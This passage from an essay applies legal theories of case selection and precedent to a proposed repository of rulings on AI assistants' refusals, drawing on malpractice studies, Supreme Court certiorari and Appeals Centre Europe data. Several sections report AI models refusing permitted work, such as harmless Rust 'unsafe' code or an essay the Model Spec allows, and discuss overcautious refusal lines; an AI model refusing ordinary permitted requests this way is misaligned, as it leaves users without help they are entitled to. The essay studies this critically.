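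Because of these rates, claims with an error made up only about 43 per cent of the claims that went to trial, although they made up 63 per cent of those on which the doctors reached a judgment. Someone who knew only about the trials would conclude that most claims were unfounded.

The study supports Priest and Klein's claim that trials are an unrepresentative sample, but gives less support to the idea that they are mostly close cases. Of the claims without an error, the doctors regarded only about one in six as a close call and found little or no evidence of error in more than half. The claims that went to trial may have been closer than the rest. The doctors could also see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgments even though they were told to ignore it.

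In early thirteenth-century England, victims of crime could prosecute offenders privately and settle with them. Judges later stopped respecting the settlements and took jury verdicts anyway. This gave Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, an unusual chance to see how juries decided cases that the parties had settled. Klerman and Lee report that juries found defendants guilty in 82 per cent of litigated cases and 37 per cent of settled ones.

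Those two percentages may be reversed. Later in the same essay, Klerman and Lee cite the study for its low rate of prosecution victories at trial. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, also count it as support for the prediction that defendants, who had more at stake, would do better in litigated cases. A 45-point difference in either direction is strong evidence of selection, but an auditor would need to know the direction to correct for it.

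New York is the exception because its courts have, since 1957, required lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds to report what each client received. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) examined these reports for 2004 to 2013 in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*. The parties had settled 84 per cent of the cases, and the average recovery was almost the same in settled and litigated cases. The amounts were also similarly distributed in the two groups. Given these similarities, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) suggests that selection bias may be small or absent.

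This is good evidence that trials in New York did not favour high-value claims over low-value ones. It is weaker evidence about how close the tried cases were, because the researchers compared trials with settlements by multiplying the damages awarded at trial by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning. A set of even contests over $100,000 and a set of certain wins worth $50,000 would have the same average value, though the two sets would give a repository very different information.

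Other researchers have had to rely on win rates. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) compared types of case and judges in American federal courts. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only around 10 per cent of cases were tried, but their win rates were often far from half where trials were common, as the fifty-per-cent limit predicts. Eisenberg, using similar federal data, rejected the prediction because win rates varied too much across districts and types of case.

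Chang and Hubbard analysed about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of cases settle. They also found that win rates moved towards 50 per cent as trials became rarer. This suggests that the tendency does not depend on American lawyers or procedure, which matters for AI because a body that hears complaints about an assistant will not work like an American court.

### When one party knows more than the other

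In Priest and Klein's model, the parties are equally well informed. Hylton (1993) and Shavell (1996) examined what happens when only one party knows how strong the case is. Hylton showed that the better-informed party generally wins more often at trial. Shavell proved that any win rate is possible, depending on the mix of cases.

In a simple example, there are three equally common kinds of defendant, with a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing at trial. Each defendant knows their own chance, but the plaintiff knows only that the three kinds exist. Damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling is free. The plaintiff does best by demanding just under $100,000 from everyone. Defendants with a 90 per cent chance of losing accept, because a trial would cost them an average of $100,000 in damages and trial costs. The others refuse and go to trial, where plaintiffs win 30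 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if every dispute had gone to trial.

The trials in this example include the weakest claims, those with a 10 per cent chance of success. One-sided information therefore produces a record that favours the informed party and includes cases that party should easily win. This would explain the malpractice results, since doctors often know better than their patients whether they made a mistake. Klerman and Lee note that unequal stakes could also explain patients' low win rate, because losing also damages a doctor's reputation.

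Klerman, Lee and Liu studied the more realistic situation in which the parties have different but overlapping information. They also dropped one of Priest and Klein's odder assumptions, that a plaintiff can always credibly threaten a trial. In the $100,000 dispute far from the standard, the plaintiff would lose money by going to court, so a sensible defendant might offer nothing. Close cases were still the most likely to go to trial in most versions of the revised model. But when one party could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that party won more than half of the trials, because it settled nearly all the cases it was likely to lose.

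A lopsided win rate is therefore compatible with a record of close cases. If users lose 80 per cent of their complaints, the recorded disputes may be clear wins for the developer, or they may all be close cases that slightly favour the developer. An auditor has to read the cases to find out which.

### From lawsuits to complaints about an AI system

When a user complains about an assistant's behaviour, the user resembles the plaintiff and the developer the defendant. Nobody has tested the litigation models on such complaints, so applying them to an AI precedent repository is an inference.

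In the running example, the legal standard corresponds to the public's line at 60 on the risk scale. Suppose users and developers estimate a request's score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the threshold for going to a decision is again 20 points. A dispute at 60 would then have a 32 per cent chance of reaching the deciding body. The chance would be about 9 per cent at 50 or 70, and about 1 per cent at 45 or 75. Decided cases would therefore cluster on both sides of the line.

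Two features of AI complaints could undermine this result. The first is that a single refused request is usually worth very little. When the cost of pursuing a complaint exceeds what the user could gain, (C − S)/J is greater than one and even a perfectly balanced dispute won't reach a decision. The disputes that do will tend to be those with a lot at stake, such as a business losing access to its account. They may be unrepresentative in ways unrelated to how close they are.

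The other is that the developer may be much better informed. It can see the results of its internal tests and of thousands of earlier complaints, although the user knows more about why they made the request. If the developer can tell which complaints it would lose, it has reason to settle those and contest the rest. It may also settle just to avoid setting a precedent, a motive that these models leave out.

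For complaints about needless refusals, the result would be a record of correct refusals with hardly any allowed cases near the line. A repository could then end up with an allowed request at 20 and a refused one at 62, the pair that led a nearest-neighbour reader to draw the line at 41. Under the Priest-Klein model, the recorded cases lie close to the correct line on both sides, but under the one-sided model they can lead the assistant to draw the line far from where it should be.

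### Choosing cases because people disagree

A repository's operators can also find cases without waiting for complaints, by showing situations to raters and keeping those on which the raters disagree. Close cases are again the most likely to get in, even though no bargaining takes place, and here simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect.

Let p be the share of the public that would allow a request. Two raters drawn independently from the public disagree if the first would allow it and the second refuse, which has a chance of p(1 − p), or the reverse, which has the same chance. The request therefore enters with a chance of

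2p(1 − p).

A dispute's chance of entering the record is 50 per cent when the public is evenly split and 9.5 per cent when it is split 95 to 5. This chance is exactly half the disagreement score that Dong and colleagues use. If 1,000 of 10,000 disputes were hard cases that divided the public evenly and the other 9,000 divided it 95 to 5, about 500 of the hard cases and 855 of the others would enter. Hard cases would then make up 37 per cent of the record, compared with 10 per cent of all disputes.

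The strength of the selection depends on the exact rule for entry, and small changes to it have large effects.

| Rule for entry | Chance at an even split | Chance at 95 to 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters disagree | 50% | 9.5% | 5 to 1 |
| At least one of five raters dissents | 94% | 23% | 4 to 1 |
| At least two of five raters are on each side | 62.5% | 2.3% | 28 to 1 |

An operator might adopt the last rule to prevent one careless rater from getting a case admitted. It would do that well, but it would also make the record far less representative. Whichever rule applies, the repository should keep the individual ratings, because without them nobody can later estimate a case's chance of entry.

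The formula also assumes that the raters are independent draws from the public. Raters with similar backgrounds may agree on questions that divide everyone else, and those questions would then be missing from the record. The same request could also count as disputed under one set of instructions and as settled under another. He and colleagues found that the five language models they tested tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise, though how strongly depended on the model and the rule. When all five received the same interpretive strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly, they usually disagreed less.

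### Using models in place of raters

Language models make it easy to search for disagreement on a large scale. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had models write requests in which the two conflict. One request, for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson, sets responsible creativity against moral instruction. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the two values.

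Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which requires at least two models to differ by three points or more. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios reached that threshold.

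To see what the selected scenarios were like, the study checked five OpenAI models' answers to them against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models judged compliance by majority vote. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested.

| | Random scenarios | Scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five models complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one model did not clearly comply | 23.9% | 82.1% |
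| None of the five clearly complied | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement to look for faults in the document and found many. For some requests, helping would break a safety rule, while refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. The scenarios chosen for disagreement would be a badly misleading sample of how the models behave, because failures are more than three times as common in them as in the random set. Even the random set consists of invented conflicts between values, not ordinary requests.

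Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of a hard case. Some models refused to write code that used "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. "Unsafe" is a technical term in Rust and the request was harmless, so an informed public would hardly be divided about it. The case would still be worth recording as a correction of a mistake, but it provides little evidence of where the public draws the line.

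The opposite error, missing a question that people might dispute, is harder to notice. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. People might disagree about whether the refusals were right, but a search for disagreement between models would tend to miss the case. Ten of the twelve models came from two companies, so their judgments are far from independent.

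Safety measures blocked many attempts to generate scenarios about biological and chemical risks before any model could disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that genuine dangers of this kind are under-represented. A repository built this way would contain many needless refusals about biology and few correct ones.

The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48 per cent of the answers, while the other two did so in about 36 per cent. In one case, a judge saw no false statement in a home-school science course that left out evolution, while another considered the omission itself inaccurate. Models can find such questions quickly, but a panel of the public would have to answer them.

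Experiments by He and colleagues on rewriting principles show how unusual the most disputed cases can be. They gave one model twelve strategies for interpreting a rule and measured disagreement between the judgments by their entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. To improve five especially ambiguous rules, they used conversations that scored at least 0.9, which for a yes-or-no judgment means a split of 8 to 4 or closer. Across 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the same five rules had average scores of only 0.27 to 0.41.

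The rewritten rules brought the averages below 0.1. But one rule had required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, and its new version requires only that a response not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe plainly satisfies the new wording but arguably fails the old one. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee agreement with what the rule's authors intended. Precedents can clarify a principle without altering its text, but if they come only from the most disputed conversations, they similarly risk departing from the principle's intended meaning in all the others.

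### Why close cases locate the line but not the frequencies

A nearest-neighbour reader needs close cases on both sides to place its line. If selection by disagreement works as the formula describes, it finds these cases with little effort, but they are also the cases that a deciding body is most likely to get wrong. In *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, Studdert and Mello (2007) re-examined the 1,452 malpractice claims and looked for outcomes that did not match the merits. Both kinds of mismatch, paying an unfounded claim and denying a sound one, were significantly more likely when the doctors had considered the claim a close call. On a single scale, a wrong ruling at 61 does little harm because it misplaces the line by only a point or two. When requests differ in several ways, the effects of an error are harder to limit, and a record without clear cases also lacks the plain refusals that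 show which facts matter.

Close cases do not show how common each kind of request is. A general assistant and a homework assistant might follow the same principle, with the public's line at 60 for both. The general assistant receives 100,000 requests spread evenly over the scale. The homework assistant also receives 100,000. Of these, 98,000 score below 50 and the other 2,000 are spread evenly between 50 and 70. If only requests between 50 and 70 can become precedents, and each has one chance in 100, the general assistant's repository will have about 200 cases and the homework assistant's about 20. In both, about half the cases will be refusals and the line will be close to 60. Yet the public would refuse 40 per cent of the requests to the general assistant and 1 per cent of those to the homework assistant.

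The missing frequencies do no harm if a model only compares each new request with similar cases in the record. A model that also picks up the proportion of refusals would become too cautious in both settings, and far more so with homework. The models that Xu and colleagues tested picked up proportions in this way with medical diagnoses. Adding more close cases would not help, since about half of them would also be refusals. The operator needs information from outside the record, either a count of the requests that never entered it or the probability that each kind of request would enter it, which can be used to reweight the cases.

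## Who raises disputes and who can keep them from a ruling

Who is involved in a dispute also affects how likely it is to enter the record. In Priest and Klein's model, both sides care only about the money at stake in their dispute. A company that faces thousands of similar complaints also cares about how a ruling on one would affect the others.

### One-time litigants and repeat players

The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), distinguished two kinds of litigant. "One-shotters" go to court occasionally, like a person injured in a car accident or a spouse seeking a divorce. "Repeat players", such as insurance companies and prosecutors, fight many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and have the resources to pursue their long-term interests. A one-shotter's claim is often either so large that losing it would be a disaster or so small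 that enforcing it costs more than it is worth. Most complaints about a single answer from an AI assistant are too small to be worth pursuing.

Galanter divides the outcome of a case into a tangible part, such as money, and a rule part, which is its effect on later cases. One-shotters care about the tangible part because they do not expect to return to court. A repeat player may give up money in one case to get a better rule or avoid a worse one, so it settles cases where it expects an unfavourable rule and takes those where it expects a favourable one to judgment. Galanter concludes that precedents will tend to favour repeat players.

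The effect can be strong. Suppose that in the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, the company also cares about the rule, because losing would cost it a further $50,000 in later cases and winning would save it $50,000. Each side still pays $15,000 for a trial or $5,000 to settle, and both agree on P, the plaintiff's chance of winning.

- The plaintiff will accept no less than $100,000 × P − $10,000.
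- The company will pay no more than $200,000 × P − $40,000.

The two sides can settle whenever P, the plaintiff's chance of success, is at least 30 per cent. Below that, the company prefers a ruling. Plaintiffs with a chance below 15 per cent would lose money by going to trial, so only claims with a 15 to 30 per cent chance of success reach a ruling. If the company did not care about the rule, two sides who agreed about P would settle every case.

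Galanter offers his argument as conjecture and notes several limits. Few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is. Settlements can work as informal precedents if claimants' lawyers tell each other about them. Employees also have their own interests. For example, a prosecutor with a weak but well-publicised case may prefer to let a judge or jury acquit than to drop the charge.

The figures he cites for the US government, from Scigliano's 1971 study, are also less one-sided than the theory might suggest. The government took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of its appeals, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so its greater selectivity seems to have added little to its success rate.

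Employment law provides some support for Galanter. Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, studied court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, an American law on workers' leave. She describes a paradox of "losing by winning", in which workers who use the law successfully often drop out of the cases judges use to interpret it. Gertner (2012), in *Losers' Rules*, reports something similar from 17 years as a federal judge. Appeals judges see one discrimination claim after another that an employee has lost, but not the strong claims that settled. Gertner cites Albiston's figure that employers won about 86 per cent of published appeal decisions in 1994 and 1995. Settlement is only one possible reason for that figure, since some claims are weak and judges do not publish every opinion.

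### Cases that ended before the Supreme Court could rule

In *Magner v. Gallagher*, landlords in St Paul, Minnesota, argued that the city's strict enforcement of its housing code hurt African-American tenants disproportionately. The question was whether the Fair Housing Act forbids policies with such a "disparate impact", or only intentional discrimination. Most federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court had never decided the question (Wermiel, 2013, *SCOTUS for law students*). The city lost in the appeals court, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear its appeal, with argument set for 29 February 2012.

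The city withdrew on 10 February because it was worried about what would happen if it won. Orrick's *Petitioners Withdraw Major Fair Housing Case Pending Before U.S. Supreme Court* (2012) quotes the city's concern that "a victory could substantially undermine important civil rights enforcement throughout the nation".

The US Justice Department, which was not a party to the case, had urged the city to withdraw. Tony West, who headed the department's civil division, later told congressional investigators that there had been "a risk of bad law". St Paul proposed linking its withdrawal to two unrelated fraud lawsuits against the city, and the department decided not to join either. In the House Oversight Committee's *Department of Justice’s (DOJ) Quid Pro Quo with St. Paul* (2013), Republican investigators called this a secret deal that cost taxpayers the chance to recover up to $200 million.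 The committee's Democrats replied that ethics officials had approved the discussions and that the department's leading expert considered one of the fraud cases weak. Both sides agree that the department wanted to keep the Court from ruling on the housing question.

The question came before the Court again in a case from Mount Holly, New Jersey. The parties settled that one too, and the Court dismissed it on 15 November 2013, less than three weeks before the date for argument (Denniston, 2013, *Mount Holly case dropped; new calendar*). The Court finally ruled on the question in June 2015, holding by five votes to four that the Act allows disparate-impact claims (SCOTUSblog, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. The Inclusive Communities Project*). The Court never issued the ruling that the department had feared, though the result might have been different on the facts of the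 earlier cases.

Outsiders can help pay for a settlement. In 1997 a New Jersey school board was about to defend its affirmative action plan before the Supreme Court, after laying off a white teacher and keeping a black colleague with equal seniority. Civil rights groups feared that the Court would use the case to restrict affirmative action. Wermiel recounts that their leaders raised more than $300,000 towards the $433,500 that the board paid to settle. Repeat players therefore include civil rights groups as well as large companies, and some avoid a ruling because they believe it would harm the public.

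Weber describes how large companies, banks and insurers in Germany end appeals when they expect to lose. Giving way in one case costs them less than a landmark ruling that could lead to many more lawsuits. Claimants' law firms did the same in a dispute over diesel cars when the court seemed ready to side with the manufacturer.

A 2024 German law limits this tactic. The Federal Court of Justice can now pick one appeal from a mass dispute as a test case. Under the text before the Bundestag, the German parliament, the court answers the legal questions even if the appeal ends without a reasoned judgment. The parties can still settle their own dispute, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out, but they can no longer stop the court from answering the questions. The court first used the procedure on 31 October 2024, in litigation over personal data scraped from Facebook. That case ended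 in an ordinary judgment, as *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025) recounts, so the court did not need its new power to answer the questions without one.

### What Appeals Centre Europe could and could not review

A party can also prevent a ruling by withholding the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, hears disputes between social media platforms and people in the European Union. It decides whether a platform followed its own policies, much as a deciding body for AI would judge whether an assistant had followed a principle. Filing is free, and the decisions are not binding.

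Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the content in dispute and may issue a default decision in the user's favour if nothing arrives within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72 per cent) were defaults. The Centre examined the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of them.

| What the platform did | Share of eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
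|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended an account | 44% | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | 16% | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left content up | 39% | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People are more likely to challenge a decision they think is wrong, so the 59 per cent is not the platforms' general error rate. If a platform made mistakes in 2 per cent of its decisions, and people were 70 times as likely to dispute a mistake as a correct decision, about 59 per cent of the disputed decisions would be wrong. An error rate of 10 per cent would give the same result if people were 13 times as likely to dispute a mistake. The overturn rate alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. The same is true of appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, another body that reviews moderation decisions.

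The figure also does not describe all the disputes that reached the Centre. Account suspensions were 44 per cent of eligible disputes but only about 5 per cent of the decisions after review. If the overturn rate for each type of dispute applied to every eligible dispute of that type, the overall rate would be about 49 per cent. This estimate corrects only for the mix of types, and the suspensions for which platforms supplied content may differ from the thousands for which they did not.

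The gap has a partly practical cause. When a platform leaves a post up, the Centre can often follow the user's link and judge the post without the platform's help. Removed posts are harder to obtain, and for a suspension the Centre needs the last post that broke the rules, which platforms sometimes say they cannot find. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Whatever the reason, a platform that supplies nothing avoids a judgment on how it interpreted the policy, and a non-binding default decision does it little harm.

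A later reader cannot learn what the policy means from a default, because nobody has compared the content with the policy. If a repository stored defaults as ordinary wins for users, users would appear to have won nearly every suspension dispute, although the Centre sided with the platform in about two-thirds of those it could examine. A model trained on this record might learn that suspensions are almost always wrong. An operator should keep defaults as evidence of which disputes went unanswered, and leave them out of the precedents.

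The overturn rate also depends on who brings the disputes. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre reviewed, all about content that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68 per cent of them. Without these disputes, its overall overturn rate would have been about 54 per cent. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025 implies a rate of about 52 per cent after review, so the later rise need not mean that the platforms had become less accurate.

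### Where a repository could find its disputes

A repository for an AI system could draw on at least six sources. Each would bring in a different set of people and problems.

| Source | Over-represented | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | People with a lot to lose, and people who know how to complain | People who reword a request or give up |
| Company logs | Frequent users and common tasks | People who do not use the product, and conversations that the company does not keep |
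| Expert workshops | Problems that professionals meet in their work | Problems that people never take to a professional |
| Online forums | Striking stories from people willing to post them | Confidential, embarrassing or dull problems |
| Advocacy groups | Harms to the people they represent | People with no organisation behind them |
| Automated testing | Situations that its designers or their models think of | Situations that neither thinks of |

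**User complaints.** Appeals Centre Europe's figures suggest that users are more likely to complain when more is at stake. It began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its largest category. Users also need to know that they can complain to bodies like the Centre, and they depend partly on the platforms to tell them. The Centre says platforms do too little of this. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, although Pinterest also has fewer users than the other platforms. The Centre's forms are available in only seven of the EU's languages, which is a further barrier.

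**Company logs.** A random sample of logs would come closest to what users ask, and would include people who reword a refused request and never complain. But the logs don't show which answers people would dispute, so someone would have to read many uncontroversial conversations to find a few useful cases. The developer also controls access to the logs. The gaps listed in the table result from how companies collect logs, and their size would differ between products.

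Experts in workshops are good at identifying facts that outsiders would overlook, and they also decide which facts the repository explores. In the University of Washington design, the language model varies the facts that the experts name, such as a person's age in Caputo's example, and is not instructed to vary any others. People who cannot afford a lawyer may face problems that the lawyers in these workshops rarely see.

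An operator can collect posts from online forums without the developer's cooperation, so they are a useful check on complaints and logs. But the forum posts that Feng and colleagues used as seed cases were about people's legal problems, not answers from an AI system. Posts that complain about an assistant may overrepresent absurd or shocking answers because those attract readers.

Advocacy groups can act as repeat players on behalf of people who would each complain only once, if at all. Most disputes from the Slovak group, digiQ, concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. The Centre overturned the platforms in 84 per cent of the digiQ disputes it reviewed.

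The same groups can fill a record with copies of one easy case. After a football match in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared black players to monkeys. The Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. Such complaints are worth making, but the twentieth ruling adds almost nothing to what the first established about the policy. An operator could instead store one precedent with a count of similar disputes. Groups can also choose cases strategically, and two well-chosen cases can be enough to teach a wrong rule.

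Automated tests can cover situations that no user has yet complained about, and they do not depend on anyone's patience or knowledge of the complaints process. The gaps in their coverage come from the models that write and select the cases. For example, the scenarios that Zhang and colleagues selected under-represented biological and chemical risks, as well as disputable questions on which all the models agreed.

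### People who never see the answer

An assistant's answer can affect someone other than the user. A manager might ask the assistant to assess job applicants, or a man might ask for help finding a former partner who has moved away. The applicants and the former partner do not see the conversation and may never learn of it. The user has reason to complain about a needless refusal but usually not about help that harms someone else.

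User complaints can supply rulings on the mistakes of an overcautious assistant, but hardly any on the mistakes of a permissive one. In the running example, if the assistant refuses all requests scoring 50 or above, users with requests from 50 to 59 can complain and win, and their cases correct the assistant. If it refuses only requests at 70 or above, it wrongly helps with those from 60 to 69, but the users who made them are satisfied. All complaints about refusals then concern requests at 70 or above, and the deciding body correctly rejects them.

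Social media has less of this problem because many posts are public and people other than the author can object to them. Disputes about content that platforms had left up accounted for nearly three-quarters of the decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made after review, and the Centre disagreed with the platforms most often in this category. A body that heard only from people who wrote the posts or owned the accounts would have received none of these disputes.

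Conversations with an assistant are mostly private, so a repository's operator would have to look for such cases deliberately. Organisations that work with victims of stalking or fraud could describe situations they have seen, and testers could then write requests that might have led to them. Logs contain the request and the answer but rarely what happened to the other person afterwards, so they are of limited help here.

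### The developer as a repeat player

An AI developer has the advantages of Galanter's repeat player and some others. It receives most complaints before anyone else does, and it can search its logs for problems that nobody has reported. A company needs the plaintiff's agreement to settle a lawsuit, but a developer can change the assistant's behaviour without the user's agreement, after which the user may have nothing left to dispute. It can do this before any outside body has heard of the problem.

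There is a strong case for letting the developer resolve a dispute by changing the assistant before a ruling. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision, which is too long for someone who needs an answer this week. A change to the assistant can also help everyone who would have met the same refusal, whereas a legal settlement may help only one plaintiff. Many mistakes, such as refusals to write harmless Rust code, don't need a ruling by a panel of the public.

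When a developer concedes a complaint and repairs the assistant, the repair leaves no precedent. Suppose the assistant refuses everything from 50 upwards, and users complain about refusals at 53, 58, 62 and 65. The developer concedes the first two complaints and moves the assistant's line to 60. It contests the other two and wins. All users now get the right answer, but the repository contains only an old allowed case at 20 and the refusals at 62 and 65. A new model that applies the nearest-neighbour rule to these cases will put the line at 41 and refuse the requests at 53 and 58 again. Nobody will notice the error until the developer replaces its model or another company starts to use the repository.

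This can happen without the developer intending it. A company might concede complaints it would lose out of consideration for the people who made them, or to keep unfavourable precedents out of the record, and an auditor cannot tell which from the repository alone. Like the prosecutor with the well-publicised case, the developer's staff might also prefer to hand over disputes that have attracted attention, so that someone else takes responsibility for the answer.

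The German procedure suggests that the developer could fix the behaviour at once and still send the original request to the deciding body for a ruling. For that to work, the developer would have to keep the request, the first answer and the date of the change, and report the complaints it conceded as well as those it contested.

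## How a deciding body chooses its cases

The deciding body may decline a dispute that someone has raised and nobody has resolved. The chance that the body accepts a dispute, a(x), depends on who chooses and what they are looking for. Researchers have studied this choice most closely at the US Supreme Court, which picks almost every case it hears.

### How the Supreme Court gained control of its docket

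For its first century, the Supreme Court had to decide most of the appeals that litigants were entitled to bring. In 1891 Congress created a new layer of appeals courts. For some kinds of case, including tax and bankruptcy, it also limited Supreme Court review to cases in which the Court issued a writ of certiorari, an order that calls up a case from the court below. An act of 1925 extended certiorari to most of the docket. According to *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (Kastellec and Lax, 2008), the justices had wanted this change so that they would no longer have to decide hundreds of routine cases each term. In 1988 Congress abolished nearly all the remaining rights of appeal. The Court could now choose to hear only bankruptcy, patent and tax cases, as *Certiorari in Important Cases* (Narechania, 2022) points out.

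The losing party in a lower court asks the U.S. Supreme Court for review by filing a petition. The justices vote on petitions at about two dozen private conferences a term, and SCOTUSblog's *Petitions* page lists those they have held over for another look. Under the Rule of Four, a custom that no statute requires, the Court takes a case if four of the nine justices want it. Deciding the case normally takes five votes. The Court rarely explains why it turns a petition down, and a refusal does not mean it agrees with the lower court.

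The Supreme Court heard 59 cases in its latest complete term, which began in October 2025 (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*). Midway through that term, Buehler reported that the Court would hear argument in fewer cases than in any term since the Civil War (2026, *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low*). Lawyers told her that the Court's culture might explain this better than its growing load of emergency appeals.

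*The Statistics* (2025), an annual count in the Harvard Law Review, breaks down all the petitions from the term before. The Court considered 4,021 and granted 68, or 1.7 per cent. It granted 64 of the 1,369 petitions from parties who had paid the filing fee, but only four of the 2,652 from people who could not afford it. A paid petition was about 31 times as likely to be granted. Many of the people who cannot pay are prisoners without a lawyer, and their petitions may be weaker on average. Because the Court gives no reasons, an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the merits of the cases and how much from the quality of the paperwork.

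The U.S. Supreme Court is most likely to take a case when lower courts have disagreed about the same point of law. If it left such disagreements unresolved, a federal statute could mean one thing in Kansas City, Kansas, and another in Kansas City, Missouri. A case that divided the lower courts is not always hard for the justices. Of the 58 cases they decided with full opinions in the 2024 term, 19 were unanimous and only eight were decided five to four.

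The Court can also choose which question a case will answer. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, a non-profit group wanted to distribute a film about Hillary Clinton without breaking campaign-finance law. After hearing the case in 2009, the justices told both sides to come back and argue whether the Court should overrule its earlier decisions on political spending by corporations. The Court did so the following year. A body that hears complaints about an AI assistant would have similar freedom. If a user complains that the assistant withheld the safe dose of a medicine, the body could rule on that request alone, or on whether the assistant may give doses to anyone who does not say why they are asking. The second ruling would rest on the same facts but govern far more requests.

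### Why judges take the cases they take

The U.S. Supreme Court's Rule 10 lists conflicts between lower courts and important questions of federal law as reasons to take a case. Under the rule, the Court rarely takes a case merely because a lower court misapplied a rule it had stated properly. Even so, the justices mostly take cases to change the result. In the 2024 term, they reversed or vacated 44 of the 59 lower-court judgments they reviewed with full opinions.

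Kastellec and Lax compare twentieth-century reversal rates, which were roughly 60 per cent at the Supreme Court and 30 per cent in the published decisions of the federal appeals courts. They think the most likely reason for the difference is that the justices look for decisions to reverse, while appeals judges have to hear routine cases too. A high reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that lower courts are usually wrong, just as the overturn rate at Appeals Centre Europe is poor evidence about platforms' general accuracy.

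To find out what else leads the justices to take a case, Narechania analysed thousands of opinions in which the Court had mentioned its reason for granting review. The docket shifted in response to wars, depressions and landmark legislation. It also shifted with the appointment of individual justices, which he finds more troubling.

One of his examples is *Allen v. Cooper*, in which a videographer who had filmed the salvage of Blackbeard's ship sued North Carolina for using his footage. Lower courts had not disagreed about the law, and the Court's precedents had nearly settled the answer. The justices took the case because an appeals court had held a federal statute invalid, which they say is usually reason enough. They declined a related case about patents in which the lower court had upheld the statute.

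This practice is defensible, since striking down a law is a serious step. But it means the Court checks for one kind of mistake more often than for the opposite kind. An AI deciding body that automatically reviewed every refusal, but reviewed answers only when somebody objected, would have the same imbalance in its record.

Political scientists have also looked for signs that justices choose cases to get results they favour. Justices and their clerks told H. W. Perry about "defensive denials", in which a justice who believes the lower court was wrong still votes against hearing the case, because they expect to lose and do not want the loss to become national precedent. Cameron, Segal and Songer found that the Court's choices in search-and-seizure cases depended on the lower court's politics as well as its decision. This makes sense if the justices use those politics to judge whether a ruling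 needs review. A conservative Supreme Court has less reason to review a liberal ruling by conservative judges, who presumably had good grounds for it, than the same ruling by liberal judges.

These motives are hard to separate. A justice who thinks a lower court was wrong can correct an error and get a preferred result with the same vote. Someone auditing a repository may only need to know that all of these motives make a(x) vary with the type of dispute, even when every judge is acting in good faith.

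### How one appointment can move the line

Four votes can put a case on the docket and five decide it, so a change in membership can affect the law even if the median judge has the same views as before. The running example shows how this could happen in an AI precedent repository.

Suppose a panel has nine members. Four want the assistant's line at 75, two want it at 60 and three want it at 45. The median member wants 60, which is also the public's line. The record contains an allowed request at 25 and a refused one at 95, so a nearest-neighbour reader puts the line midway between them, at 60. The four permissive members vote to hear a dispute at 55. The panel correctly allows it by six votes to three, and the reader's line moves to 75.

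Suppose instead that one of the four had retired beforehand and been replaced by someone who wants the line at 45. The median is still 60, but the restrictive members now have the four votes, and they choose a dispute at 65. The panel refuses it six to three, which is also correct, and the line moves to 45. That one appointment changes the treatment of 30 requests in every hundred, although the median member and the public agree with every decision in both versions.

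The other five members can undo the damage in either version if they notice what the first ruling did and a suitable dispute is available. If they follow the ruling at 55 with a dispute at 65, or the reverse, the line returns to 60.

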